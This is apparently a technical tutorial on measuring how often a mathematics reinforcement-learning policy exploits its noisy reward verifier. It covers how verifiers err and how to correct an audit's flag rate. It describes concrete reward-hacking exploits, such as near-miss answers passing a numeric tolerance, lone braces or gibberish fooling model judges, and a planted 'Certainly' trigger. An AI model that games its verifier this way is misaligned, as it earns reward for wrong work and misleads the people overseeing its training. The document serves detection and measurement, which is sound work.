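# Estimating the exploit rate of a mathematics RL policy when every reference checker is noisy

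## The exploit rate and why no single checker settles it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by using an automatic check, rather than a human rater, to decide whether an answer earns a reward. Mathematics suits the method because many problems have a short final answer that a program can compare with a stored key. But the check makes mistakes, and a model can learn to rely on them to earn rewards for wrong answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The exploit rate measures how often this happens. Estimating it requires a second check on the same answers, which also makes mistakes.

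### The reward loop

The policy is the language model in training, and each answer it writes is an output, or rollout. The policy samples several outputs for every problem, say eight. The training verifier (V) extracts the final answer from each one, puts it into a standard form, compares it with the key and returns 1 or 0. A common training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each output against the others for the same problem. It subtracts the group's mean reward from the output's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the output's advantage (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error). Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

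Suppose V accepts three outputs out of eight. Each accepted output gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If one of the three is wrong, it still gets +1.29, because the advantage depends only on which outputs V accepts. If all eight outputs on a harder problem are wrong and V accepts one by mistake, that output gets about +2.65. A wrongly accepted output is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems the policy cannot yet solve, where no correct outputs are accepted alongside it.

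Verifiers come in two main kinds. A rule-based verifier applies hand-written rules to decide whether two expressions are equal. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) stresses that such a program is "not a mathematical oracle", because extraction, normalisation and comparison are each a design decision that can go wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of pairs that rules struggle to match, such as 0.5π and 90° in a geometry problem, or "3 hours" and "180 minutes". A model-based verifier is a second language model that judges the answer against the key. It handles unusual notation better, but certain strings can make it accept nonsense. Huang and colleagues also use a hybrid in which the model checks only answers that the rules have rejected, so the model can add acceptances but never remove one.

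How much the choice of checker matters depends on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares the two kinds of checker as training rewards and reports that the resulting models differed little on a dataset of numbers and simple expressions, but by a large amount on one whose answers were complex mathematical objects.

### What counts as correct

For the rates below, an output is correct when its final answer is equivalent to the problem's true answer, which may differ from the answer key. If the true answer is 12 but a typo makes the key 21, an output of 21 is a false positive (V accepts a wrong answer) and an output of 12 is a false negative (V rejects a correct one), even though V compared both outputs with the key correctly. Defining "correct" as "matches the key" would leave both errors out of the count, and a second checker that uses the same key would also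 miss them.

A stricter target also requires sound reasoning, so accepting a right answer reached through flawed steps counts as a false positive, as Gupta and Joshi point out. This can change the measured rate a lot. Say a policy writes 1,000 outputs, of which 400 have the right final answer, and V accepts 12 of the 600 wrong ones, or 2%. If 50 of the 400 relied on bad reasoning and V accepted 45 of those, the stricter target gives 57 false positives among 650 wrong outputs, or 8.8%, for the same policy and verifier.

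The stricter target also needs a different checker. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) uses two components, one to check the final answer and one to check whether the reasoning justifies it. The second check is hard to automate. In one case from *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions step by step, a model claimed a general identity after proving it for a single input. The model-based verifier under test passed the step, but human annotators caught the error. The final-answer target is the sensible default because it is more tractable and is what the reward in most mathematical RLVR is meant to measure.

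### Three rates for the same errors

With the target fixed, let π be the policy's accuracy, the true share of all its outputs that are correct. Three different rates describe V's wrong acceptances:

- The false-positive rate, α, is the share of wrong outputs that V accepts.
- The joint rate, P(accepted and wrong), is the share of all outputs that are wrong and still earn the reward. It equals α(1 − π).
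- The false discovery rate, φ, is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong.

Converting between them takes one more quantity, the share of correct outputs that V accepts. Call it c. Then:

acceptance rate = cπ + α(1 − π)

φ = α(1 − π) / acceptance rate

α = φ × acceptance rate / (1 − π)

The acceptance rate is the average reward, which every training log includes. Multiplying it by φ gives the joint rate, so either φ or the joint rate can be computed from the other. α is harder to compute because it also depends on π, which nobody observes. Correct accepted outputs make up (1 − φ) × acceptance rate of all outputs, so π equals that product divided by c, and an error in c causes an error in α.

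Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, build their corrections for noisy training on the same two error rates. They treat V as a channel that flips the true reward at random, so a wrong output earns α on average and a correct one earns c. This assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of being accepted. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers can break this assumption, for instance when a particular phrase raises the chance of acceptance, and in that case they interpret the two rates as averages. Averages may be good enough for correcting training, but they are inadequate for measuring exploitation because they hide whether the policy is moving towards the wrong outputs that V accepts.

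### Accidental errors and exploitable ones

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A random error is independent of the problem and the output, given whether the output is correct. The policy cannot cause such errors, so their rate stays constant through training. A systematic error depends on some property of the problem or the output, such as a keyword or the distance from the right answer. Its rate can change during training because the policy may learn to produce or avoid that property.

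Xin found a systematic error in a rule-based checker that allows a relative difference of one part in 10,000. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. The false-positive rate averaged 16.0% over 1,287 test pairs, but it was 0% for the smaller reference answers and 100% for the larger ones.

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic error exploitable only if it is a false positive that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behavior. A policy that misses a five-digit answer by exactly one has usually nearly solved the problem, so Xin's loophole is probably a poor target for most policies. A wide tolerance on sums that are easy to approximate is a much better target. When Egashira and colleagues trained on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that accepted relative errors up to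 a fixed threshold (10% in the strictest setting), α rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps.

Egashira and colleagues also found that whether a trigger spread depended on how often the triggering behaviour appeared at the start and whether outputs showing it did better or worse than their group on the true reward. Behaviours that went with wrong answers tended to take over and ruin the policy if they were common at the start, but mostly faded if they were rare, because correct outputs also earned rewards and crowded them out. A low α before training is therefore weak reassurance, because it does not show which behaviours make it up.

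The exploit rate counts only wrong accepted outputs that come from patterns the policy has learned because they earn reward, not accidental acceptances. A single output rarely shows which kind it is. For example, an answer of 10,001 when the key is 10,000 could be a slip, or the policy could have learned that near misses earn reward. Two measures avoid this problem.

The first measure is growth in α over a baseline, which is the untrained policy's α on the same problems with the same verifier. Any later excess over that baseline counts as exploitation. The problems must be the same because the verifier wrongly accepts some kinds of answer more often than others. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, made a similar comparison for code, where the verifier is a set of tests that lets some wrong programs pass. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not trend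 upwards over 400 training steps. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the same wrong output was at least as common among the false positives of untrained models as among those of trained ones. Zhang interprets this as training selecting errors that were already there, and limits the claim to small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and short runs. Evidently, a leaky verifier can reward a lot of wrong work without detectable exploit growth. However, the measure gives only a net figure, so if one accidental error fades while the policy learns a new exploit, the two partly cancel.

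The second measure counts wrong accepted outputs that show an identified pattern. In one exploited run, Huang and colleagues traced most of the false acceptances to two patterns, a lone character such as "{" and long stretches of gibberish, and a simple script could count either. The count is a lower bound because it includes only patterns that have already been noticed. It also has to exclude correct outputs. When Egashira and colleagues made their verifier accept anything containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned properly, so counting every output with the word would have greatly overstated the number of wrong answers.

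### Why the choice of rate matters

In this example, a policy improves from 40% to 70% accuracy while V accepts 90% of correct answers throughout. The table gives counts per 1,000 outputs.

| | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | α | φ | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% accuracy | 360 | 12 | 2% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| 70% accuracy, same α | 630 | 6 | 2% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 70% accuracy, same φ | 630 | 21 | 7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |

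In the second row, V still accepts one wrong output in fifty, and the policy's wrong answers are of the same kind as before. But φ drops from 3.2% to 0.9%, only because the policy produces fewer wrong outputs and more correct ones, so anyone watching φ would mistakenly think the reward signal had become cleaner.

The third row is the dangerous case because φ is flat, which looks like stability, while α has risen from 2% to 7%. At the old α, the 300 wrong outputs would have produced 6 false acceptances, but they produced 21. By the growth measure, the additional 15 are exploitation, which is 1.5% of all outputs, or 2.3% of accepted ones.

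The same arithmetic slightly qualifies Zhang's result, because a share of rewarded programs is a φ, not an α. Accuracy rose during those runs, so a flat share implies some rise in α. That rise is probably small, since accuracy on held-out tasks was less than three percentage points above the untrained model's, unless accuracy rose much more on the training tasks.

α is therefore the rate to track for exploitation. But an audit of accepted outputs gives φ, and converting φ to α requires c, the share of correct answers that V accepts. In the third row, V accepts 90% of correct answers. An auditor who assumed it accepts all of them would infer an accuracy of 63% and an α of 5.7% instead of 7%.

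### When a second checker disagrees

This arithmetic assumes that we know which accepted outputs are wrong. In practice, an auditor has a reference checker (R), meaning any other fallible check on the same outputs, and a list of flags, the accepted outputs that R rejects. A flag may mean that V accepted a wrong answer or that R rejected a correct one. In the second row of the table, if R catches all 6 wrong outputs but also flags 3% of the 630 correct ones, it produces about 25 flags, of which about 19 are R's mistakes.

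In one published audit, Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that earned a reward in one set of runs and then failed a second, larger test suite. Only 47.57% were verifiably wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests in the second suite, inputs that the task didn't allow, or time limits. Zhang's first adjudication rules put the figure at 68.84%, and it fell as further rules excluded more of these cases.

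Mathematics has the same problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, graded six models with a strict symbolic verifier and sorted their failures by type. The largest type covered 33–48% of problems, depending on the model. It covered 24–37% after they removed problems that a language model had marked as grading or format errors, though the language model can also be wrong.

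There is also no safe rule for which checker to believe. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* manually inspected 17 disagreements between a cheap verifier and GPT-5.4, and found GPT-5.4 right in 13 and the cheap verifier right in 4. Human grades do not automatically settle disagreements either. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a stronger model blindly re-graded 40 proofs on which automatic judges and a human grader had disagreed, and it agreed with the judges on 18. The paper cautions that a model's disagreement does not by itself make the human grade doubtful, and treats the result only as evidence that most of these disputes were not clear-cut mistakes by the judges.

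A gap between two checkers therefore mixes V's wrong acceptances with R's wrong rejections, and it leaves out every wrong answer that both accept. Separating those parts requires estimating how often each checker errs in each direction.

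## How often each kind of checker is wrong

Two rates describe a reference checker's errors on accepted outputs. Flag sensitivity, s, is the share of the wrong ones that it flags, and the false-flag rate, f, is the share of the correct ones that it flags. Published audits rarely report either. Most report precision (the share of a checker's acceptances that are correct), recall (the share of correct answers that it accepts) or plain accuracy, usually measured on outputs that no training verifier has filtered. These numbers are good enough for choosing a reference checker, but they are a poor substitute for measuring s and f on the run itself.

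### Rule-based checkers on real answers

Huang and colleagues sampled 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training datasets and collected 2,000 model answers per dataset. They had GPT-4o label every answer by comparing it with the key, then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

The checkers almost never accepted an answer that GPT-4o had marked wrong. Precision was above 99% in every case except Hugging Face's Math-Verify on the difficult Skywork-OR1 dataset, where it was 98.8%. Recall was much lower. The paper reports an average of 86% for rule-based checkers, but that figure matches only the VERL checker, the simplest of the three, which mostly compares strings. Math-Verify and the Qwen-Math checker, which parse the LaTeX markup that models use for formulas, averaged 92–93%.

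Recall also varied by dataset. It was 92–95% on MATH, 78–88% on Skywork-OR1 and only 35–58% on general science questions. Recall fell as the answering model got stronger, because stronger models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare. For example, a checker rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the answer key gave the equivalent binomial coefficient C(n, 4).

If an auditor uses such a checker as R, its 93% recall suggests a false-flag rate of up to about 7%. At 7%, 1,000 accepted outputs of which 20 are wrong would produce about 69 false flags and at most 20 true ones. The rate should be lower if V is also rule-based, because V will have already rejected many of the awkward forms. Rule-based rejections still deserve suspicion, though. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct.

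The high precision also doesn't establish that α is low. Precision is 1 − φ, so like φ it depends partly on the policy's accuracy. Suppose 80% of a policy's outputs are correct, and a checker accepts 93% of the correct outputs and has a precision of 99%. Out of 1,000 outputs, it accepts 744 correct ones and 7 or 8 of the 200 wrong ones, so α is about 3.8%.

### Probes with known verdicts

Huang and colleagues' figures depend on GPT-4o's labels being right. Xin avoids needing a labeller by constructing test answers whose correct verdict is known in advance:

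1. Take an answer key, such as 1/2.
2. Rewrite it in a way that cannot change its value, for example by adding a full stop or using another LaTeX command for the same fraction. The right verdict is "accept", so any rejection is a false negative.
3. Separately, alter the key in a way that must change its value, for example by adding 1. The right verdict is "reject", so any acceptance is a false positive.
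4. Run the checker on each altered answer against the original key, and record crashes and timeouts separately from rejections.

Xin applied 43 kinds of alteration to 4,990 keys and ran four checkers, which gave 307,420 verdicts. Each checker was scored only on the answer forms it claims to handle. A simple string normaliser accepted 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. A cascade that tries string, numeric and symbolic comparison in turn accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% in its default LaTeX setting and 53.8% when restricted to plain expressions. About 2,000 of the keys were synthetic, because sets and intervals are very rare in the real datasets. Without the synthetic keys, the range of acceptance rates narrows to 57.5–88.3%.

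In the default setting, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures. For example, the checker accepted 1/2 but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Trimming the answers before comparison would probably remove most of these false flags with almost no extra work.

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, but by the audit's counts, about half of those disagreements involve forms, such as sets and certain LaTeX fractions, that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to read. Even so, a flag rate from Math-Verify means little unless the auditor also reports the setting.

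The cascade's tolerance lets through off-by-one answers to keys of 10,000 or more, while the other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. A test made only of equivalent rewrites would have missed this fault, because the cascade was right on every rewrite for which it returned a verdict. Its 16.0% average is the share of test keys that were 10,000 or more, and would have been 2% if only 2% of the keys had been that large. Splitting the results by key size shows the fault even when the average is low.

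Such probes can prove that a checker fails on a given form, but they do not measure how often the policy writes that form. A policy's outputs are not rewrites of the key, and its wrong answers are seldom the key plus one. Checkers can therefore differ much less on real outputs than on probes. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, scored 199,984 real outputs from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with four rule configurations that ranged from exact string matching to flexible numeric comparison. The configurations accepted between 24.7% and 26.3% of the outputs, a gap of 1.6 points, compared with 41 points between the checkers in the rewrite audit. The two studies used different checkers, so the comparison is rough. Probes also miss any exploit that their designers did not think of.

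### Accuracy by answer form

Xin also collected human labels for 5,556 of those real outputs. The sample deliberately covers many answer forms and includes outputs on which the rule configurations agreed and others on which they disagreed. For three of the checkers, the table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label. Loose matching compares strings after tidying whitespace and LaTeX commands. CompassVerifier-3B is a small language model trained to judge answers against a key.

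| Answer form | Labelled outputs | Loose string match | Flexible numeric | CompassVerifier-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small numbers | 900 | 77.0 | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Large numbers | 648 | 91.2 | 97.6 | 94.9 |
| Numbers with a unit in LaTeX text | 340 | 60.3 | 100.0 | 94.6 |
| Fractions | 900 | 95.3 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| Square roots | 680 | 96.8 | 91.7 | 96.8 |
| Intervals and tuples | 728 | 96.0 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
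| Other symbolic answers | 900 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 96.0 |
| Answers ending in a full stop | 136 | 83.8 | 75.0 | 86.7 |

No checker is best on every row. Numeric comparison is clearly the best choice for numbers but does worse on square roots and other symbolic answers. An auditor could therefore choose R separately for each form of answer. Xin tried this and reached 97.1% accuracy on the 55.6% of outputs that the method covered, but she used the same labels to choose the checkers and to score them, which biases the accuracy upward.

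The columns are not strictly comparable either. Flexible numeric comparison returned a verdict on only 36.4% of the labelled outputs. Xin ran CompassVerifier-3B on 2,367 of the labelled outputs, prioritizing those where the rules disagreed, so its overall accuracy of 94.9% was measured on an unusually hard selection. The sample is also not a random draw from the policy's outputs, so none of the percentages estimates how often the checker is wrong during training.

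### Model judges

Benchmarks for model judges also usually score them by accuracy, which merges s and f into one number. *AutoVerifier* (2026), which builds a checker out of code modules with a fallback verifier, reports average accuracy across four such benchmarks: VerifyBench, VerifyBench-Hard, SCI-VerifyBench and VerifierBench.

A judge that scores 95% on a benchmark where half the answers are correct might flag 90% of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones, or all of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones. On 1,000 accepted outputs of which 30 are wrong, the first judge would produce 27 flags, all correct, while the second would produce 127, of which 97 are mistakes. Someone choosing between judges needs the two error rates separately, or at least the benchmark's raw counts.

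Judges differ widely in the studies that report both kinds of error. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Cai and colleagues found that a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Used as a reference checker, that verifier would miss about a third of the wrong answers that V accepts, assuming these are no harder to catch than other wrong answers. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. In another study in the survey, AceMath-7B-RM erred in the other direction, accepting only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejecting 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers in that study were synthetic corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude that judges lean towards accepting answers, with exceptions.

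Error rates also depend on difficulty. The survey reports that general-purpose language models lose about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lose 8. Huang and colleagues tested judges on all the answers from the 32-billion-parameter model, and then on only those that Math-Verify had not accepted. General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for checking, had a recall of 96–98% on the full set and 80–93% on the remainder. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model without that training, recall dropped from 88–94% to 44–77%. The full set had contained many easy matches, and removing them left comparisons that were difficult for any checker.

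An audit of accepted outputs has the opposite mixture. Most of the outputs are easy matches, so a good judge should produce few false flags. But V has already accepted every wrong answer in the audit, and neither of Huang and colleagues' tests measures how many of those a judge would catch. That makes s the harder of the two rates to guess from published work.

The information a judge receives also limits what it can catch. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that CompassVerifier's judge receives the problem, the key and the response, and returns "correct", "incorrect" or "invalid". It is instructed to compare only the final answers and ignore errors in the reasoning. The version of the prompt in *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) also instructs the judge to rely on the standard answer without solving the problem again. These instructions suit the final-answer target, but a judge that follows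 them will accept an output that matches a wrong key.

A judge without the key could in principle catch that error, since it has to assess the answer on its merits. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that one such judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger. The judge also wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% in the easiest. This weakness on hard problems is especially bad for measuring exploitation, because a single wrongly accepted output gets the largest advantage there under GRPO.

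Some judges also accept empty or meaningless answers. Huang and colleagues found this fault in judges that write out reasoning before giving a verdict, including some trained for checking. Judges that output a verdict directly were much more robust. General-verifier had the best recall in the static test but was among the judges with this fault. A judge can therefore be accurate on an ordinary benchmark and still accept such answers, so an auditor should test for this separately before relying on it.

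### Human graders and answer keys

Huang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against two human annotators on 1,000 answers, 200 from each of the four mathematical datasets and 200 from a general science one. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.93. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If 70% of the answers were correct, two raters who each said "correct" 70% of the time at random would agree on 58% of answers. A kappa of 0.93 then means that GPT-4o and a human disagree on about 3% of answers. This level of agreement is excellent for comparing checkers whose recall differs by ten points, but less adequate for estimating an exploit rate of 2%. The disagreement also makes the precision figures above less certain, since wrong acceptances, at 1% or less, are rarer than disputes over the labels. GPT-4o's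 mistakes are probably concentrated in the difficult comparisons, though, and most answers that a rule-based checker accepts are easy ones.

Xin reports that two annotators labelled the 5,556 outputs and agreed perfectly on the 200 that both labelled (kappa 1.00). She calls this atypical for a task with ambiguous cases. She warns that the annotators could still share a bias, such as the same unstated conventions for borderline answers, and recommends a blinded replication. Even taken at face value, zero disagreements in 200 outputs is statistically compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 1.5%.

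Agreement can be far lower when the question requires more judgement. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a benchmark of mathematical problems from wireless communications, five experts decided which problems were fit to include, and their kappa was 0.164. Screening problems is a much vaguer task than comparing two final answers, so this figure does not estimate grading error. PRM800K, a dataset of human judgements on individual steps of mathematical solutions, is closer to grading, and Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that about 20% of its labels are wrong. An auditor who adopts the stricter target of sound reasoning as well as a right answer should expect noisier human labels than the final-answer studies suggest.

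In both final-answer studies, the annotators could see the key. Huang and colleagues gave their annotators and GPT-4o the same instructions, to decide whether the answer was equivalent to the key. High agreement therefore means that people and the model compare answers in the same way. If the key is wrong, both will give the wrong label, and kappa will still be high.

There is little evidence on how often mathematical keys are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and Kang tried to build a dataset of wrong labels by collecting a model's supposedly wrong answers. Of those answers, 16.4% were correct but had been rejected because the keys were incomplete or the equivalence checks had failed. This figure is a share of the rejected answers, so it doesn't measure how often keys are wrong, and it combines bad keys with bad comparisons.

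A wrong key mainly makes V reject correct answers, which lowers c, the share of correct outputs that V accepts. It causes a wrong acceptance only when the policy makes the same mistake as the key, which limits the harm to an audit of accepted outputs. Gupta and Joshi survey a study of training on majority votes, where the policy's most common answer serves as the key. Only 37% of these keys were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were right because most wrong answers did not match the wrong key.

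Training can weaken this protection, because GRPO reinforces any output that matches a wrong key. The remedy is to have someone solve a sample of the problems without seeing the key, starting with those where most of the policy's outputs give the same answer and the key gives a different one. Such agreement only suggests that the key is wrong, since the majority answer can also be wrong. In one study, it was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems, which are harder.

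### When a checker gives no verdict

A checker can also crash, run out of time, fail to parse an answer or decline to judge. Many pipelines return 0 in all these cases, the same as for a rejection. Xin points out that a checker which crashed on every answer of some form would then appear to have a false-positive rate of 0% on that form. The cascade in the rewrite audit returned no verdict on sets or unreduced fractions. Xin therefore reports coverage, the share of inputs that get a verdict, separately from the error rates, and writes "N/A" where coverage is zero.

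How missing verdicts are counted matters most when flags are rare. Suppose that, of 1,000 accepted outputs, R accepts 930, rejects 20 and returns nothing for 50. Counting the 50 as rejections gives a flag rate of 7.0%, and counting them as acceptances gives 2.0%. Dropping them gives 2.1%, but this assumes that R would have flagged the missing outputs as often as the rest. That is unlikely if the policy has learned to produce gibberish, since a parser is more likely to fail on gibberish than on an ordinary number. It is safer to report the range from 2.0% to 7.0% and have a person read some of the 50.

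Missing verdicts are common enough to matter. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) excluded 1,682 of 63,876 records, or 2.6%, because the output was truncated, the key could not be parsed or generation had failed, and its conclusions cover only the rest. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 16.12% of the outputs in the high-effort setting hit the length limit, and the paper warns that its comparison of effort levels cannot be separated from the effect of that limit. A training run can have the same problem if outputs get longer, because the share without a verdict will then change between checkpoints.

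An audit log should therefore allow at least three values for R (accept, reject and no verdict) and record the reason for each missing verdict. CompassVerifier's "invalid" label should count as no verdict until someone has checked the responses that received it. *AutoVerifier* goes further and separately reports the fallback verifier's accuracy on answers for which every code module returned no verdict.

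### Matching the reference checker to the training verifier

R is usually most useful when the wrong answers it accepts differ from those V accepts. If V is a model judge that may accept meaningless answers, a rule-based R is a good choice because a meaningless string will almost never equal the key, although R will also falsely flag some answers in unusual notation. If V is rule-based, its wrong acceptances are more likely to come from a numeric tolerance or from extracting the wrong part of the output, so exact comparison or a model judge that reads the whole answer is more likely to catch them. Checkers of different kinds can still fail on the same outputs, most obviously when they use the same wrong key.

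| Checker | Usual direction of error | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| String or symbolic rules | Rejects correct answers | Unusual notation, units, stray punctuation, wrong keys |
| Numeric rules with a tolerance | Accepts near misses, and often gives no verdict on non-numeric answers | Errors smaller than the tolerance, especially with large keys |
| Model judge with the key | Often accepts wrong answers, though some judges mostly reject correct ones | Empty or meaningless answers, wrong keys |
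| Model judge without the key | Accepts a strong policy's wrong answers and rejects correct answers to hard problems | Problems that the judge cannot solve itself |
| Human grader with the key | Few errors on final answers, in a direction that studies seldom report | Wrong keys, conventions common to all the graders |
| Answer key | Causes rejections of correct answers, and acceptances only of wrong answers that match its mistake | Its own errors, which pass to every checker that uses it |

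## Sampling outputs and correcting one checker's disagreement rate

The simplest audit is to run the chosen reference checker, R, on a sample of accepted outputs and count how many it flags. A short formula then corrects the flagged share for R's mistakes to estimate φ, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. But the estimate depends heavily on R's false-flag rate, and the sample often contains much less information than you would expect from its size.

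### Drawing the sample

The auditor should sample from the training logs, since those hold the outputs that V rewarded. Fresh outputs from a saved checkpoint can differ from the logged ones, for instance if the sampling temperature or the mix of problems has changed. The auditor picks a range of training steps, lists every output that V accepted in that range and draws from the list at random.

For each sampled output, the auditor should store the problem, the key, the full text, both checkers' verdicts, and each checker's version and settings. An update to R can change the flag rate even when the policy stays the same. With the stored text, the auditor can run the old and new versions of R on the same outputs and see how much of the change comes from R.

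The record must also include each output's chance of selection, because some sampling designs favour certain outputs. Suppose a run contains 500 easy problems with eight accepted outputs each, of which 1% are wrong, and 500 hard problems with one accepted output each, of which 10% are wrong. Then 90 of the 4,500 accepted outputs are wrong, so φ is 2%. An auditor who takes one accepted output per problem draws half the sample from hard problems and finds 5.5% wrong. Weighting each output by one divided by its chance of selection (8 for the easy problems and 1 for the hard ones) brings the estimate back to 2%.

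### Why eight rollouts are not eight observations

Outputs for the same problem tend to have answers in the same form, so a checker tends to treat them alike. If R cannot parse the way a policy writes intervals, it will probably flag all eight outputs for a problem whose answer is an interval, and the last seven flags add very little information beyond the first.

Xin measured how strongly errors cluster in this way, using 24,998 groups of eight outputs from Qwen2.5-1.5B. Her measure is the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is about 0 if errors in the same group are no more alike than errors in different groups, and 1 if a checker always errs on all eight outputs or on none. With k outputs per group,

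ρ = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) × MS_W)

where MS_B (the between-group mean square) measures how much the error rate varies from group to group, and MS_W measures how much errors vary inside a group. Xin's estimate was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.56. Survey statisticians turn such a correlation into a design effect, the factor by which clustering shrinks a sample:

design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

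effective sample size = number of outputs / design effect

For groups of eight, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, so eight rollouts provide as much information as about 1.70 independent ones. An audit of 8,000 rollouts from 1,000 problems therefore provides as much information as about 1,700 independent rollouts. An auditor who ignores this will report a standard error less than half the correct size.

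The correlation varies a lot by answer form. It was about zero for answers with a unit in LaTeX text, 0.38 for small numbers and 0.69 for square roots. It was also higher (0.66) in a partial set of outputs from a 7-billion-parameter model, although Xin treats that comparison as exploratory because the larger model was also quantized (stored at lower numerical precision). Estimates of ρ from small samples are unreliable. For answers that were large numbers, the estimate rose from 0 with 29 groups to 0.66 with 243.

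Some of the correlation may reflect how hard the problems are. Even if a checker's errors on any given problem were independent, they would still be concentrated in the groups from problems that often cause errors. Xin does not separate this effect from the effect of a common answer form. The distinction hardly matters for the standard error of an audit as long as the problems are sampled from a larger pool, because a different sample of problems would give a different flag rate in either case.

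A bigger reservation is that Xin computed 0.53 over all rollouts, not only accepted ones, and from rule-based verdicts against the keys instead of her human labels. It is a reasonable planning value, but the auditor should compute ρ for R's flags on the accepted outputs in the run, which requires no human labels. Groups will also be smaller, since V rarely accepts all eight rollouts. With an average of three accepted outputs per problem and the same ρ, the design effect is roughly 2.1.

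One way to avoid the problem is to take one accepted output per problem, with the weights described above. This is sensible when R is expensive to run, because another rollout of the same problem adds much less than a new problem does. The alternative is to keep every output and resample whole problems, a procedure known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. From the 1,000 problems in the sample, draw 1,000 at random with replacement.
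2. Keep all the accepted outputs of each problem drawn, and recompute the estimate.
3. Repeat several hundred times (Xin used 400) and use the spread of the results as the standard error.

### From the flag rate to φ

Let d be the flag rate, the share of accepted outputs that R flags. Adding the real flags to the false ones gives

d = φs + (1 − φ)f

where s is the flag sensitivity and f the false-flag rate. Collecting the terms in φ gives d = f + φ(s − f), and therefore

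φ = (d − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it since to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges. The paper estimates the share of correct answers instead of wrong ones, but its formula is the same with the labels swapped.

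Suppose φ is 2%, s is 95% and f is 7%. Out of 10,000 accepted outputs, 200 are wrong, and R flags 190 of them. R also flags 686 of the 9,800 correct ones, for a total of 876 flags, a rate of 8.8%. Only 22% of the flagged outputs are wrong. An auditor who reported the raw flag rate would overstate φ more than fourfold. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high whenever φ is below 58%, which covers any run an auditor is likely to see.

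The correction recovers the true rate if the auditor knows both error rates: (8.76 − 7) / (95 − 7) = 2%. But if the auditor takes f to be 8% instead of 7%, the estimate drops to 0.9%, and at 6% it rises to 3.1%. An error of one percentage point in f therefore moves the estimate by about 1.1 points, more than half the true rate.

An error in s affects the estimate much less than an error in f, because s applies to the 2% of accepted outputs that are wrong, while f applies to the 98% that are correct. If the auditor takes s to be 85% instead of 95%, the estimate rises only from 2.0% to 2.3%. An auditor who knows nothing about s can set it to 100%, which gives the lowest value of φ that fits the flag rate and f, 1.9% in this example.

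It is easy to get f wrong by one percentage point. Suppose R falsely flags 1% of correct numerical answers and 15% of correct symbolic ones. A labelled set split evenly between the two gives an f of 8%. If the audited outputs are 57% numerical, their true f is 7%, and the auditor will report 0.9% when the exploit rate is 2%. Lee and colleagues suggest grouping outputs that a judge treats differently, estimating error rates and correcting within each group, and combining the results. This works well if each group has enough labels, but a group with only 20 labels will add more noise than the split removes.

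### Measuring the error rates on accepted outputs

Error rates measured on all outputs can be badly wrong for an audit of accepted ones, especially if R resembles V.

Suppose the policy writes 10,000 wrong outputs. R rejects 95% of them, missing 500, and V accepts 200. If the checkers' errors were independent, R would catch about 190 of those 200, and s would be 95%. But if both use the same numeric tolerance, R will accept most of the wrong outputs that V accepts. If 150 of V's 200 are among R's 500 misses, R catches only 50, and s is 25%.

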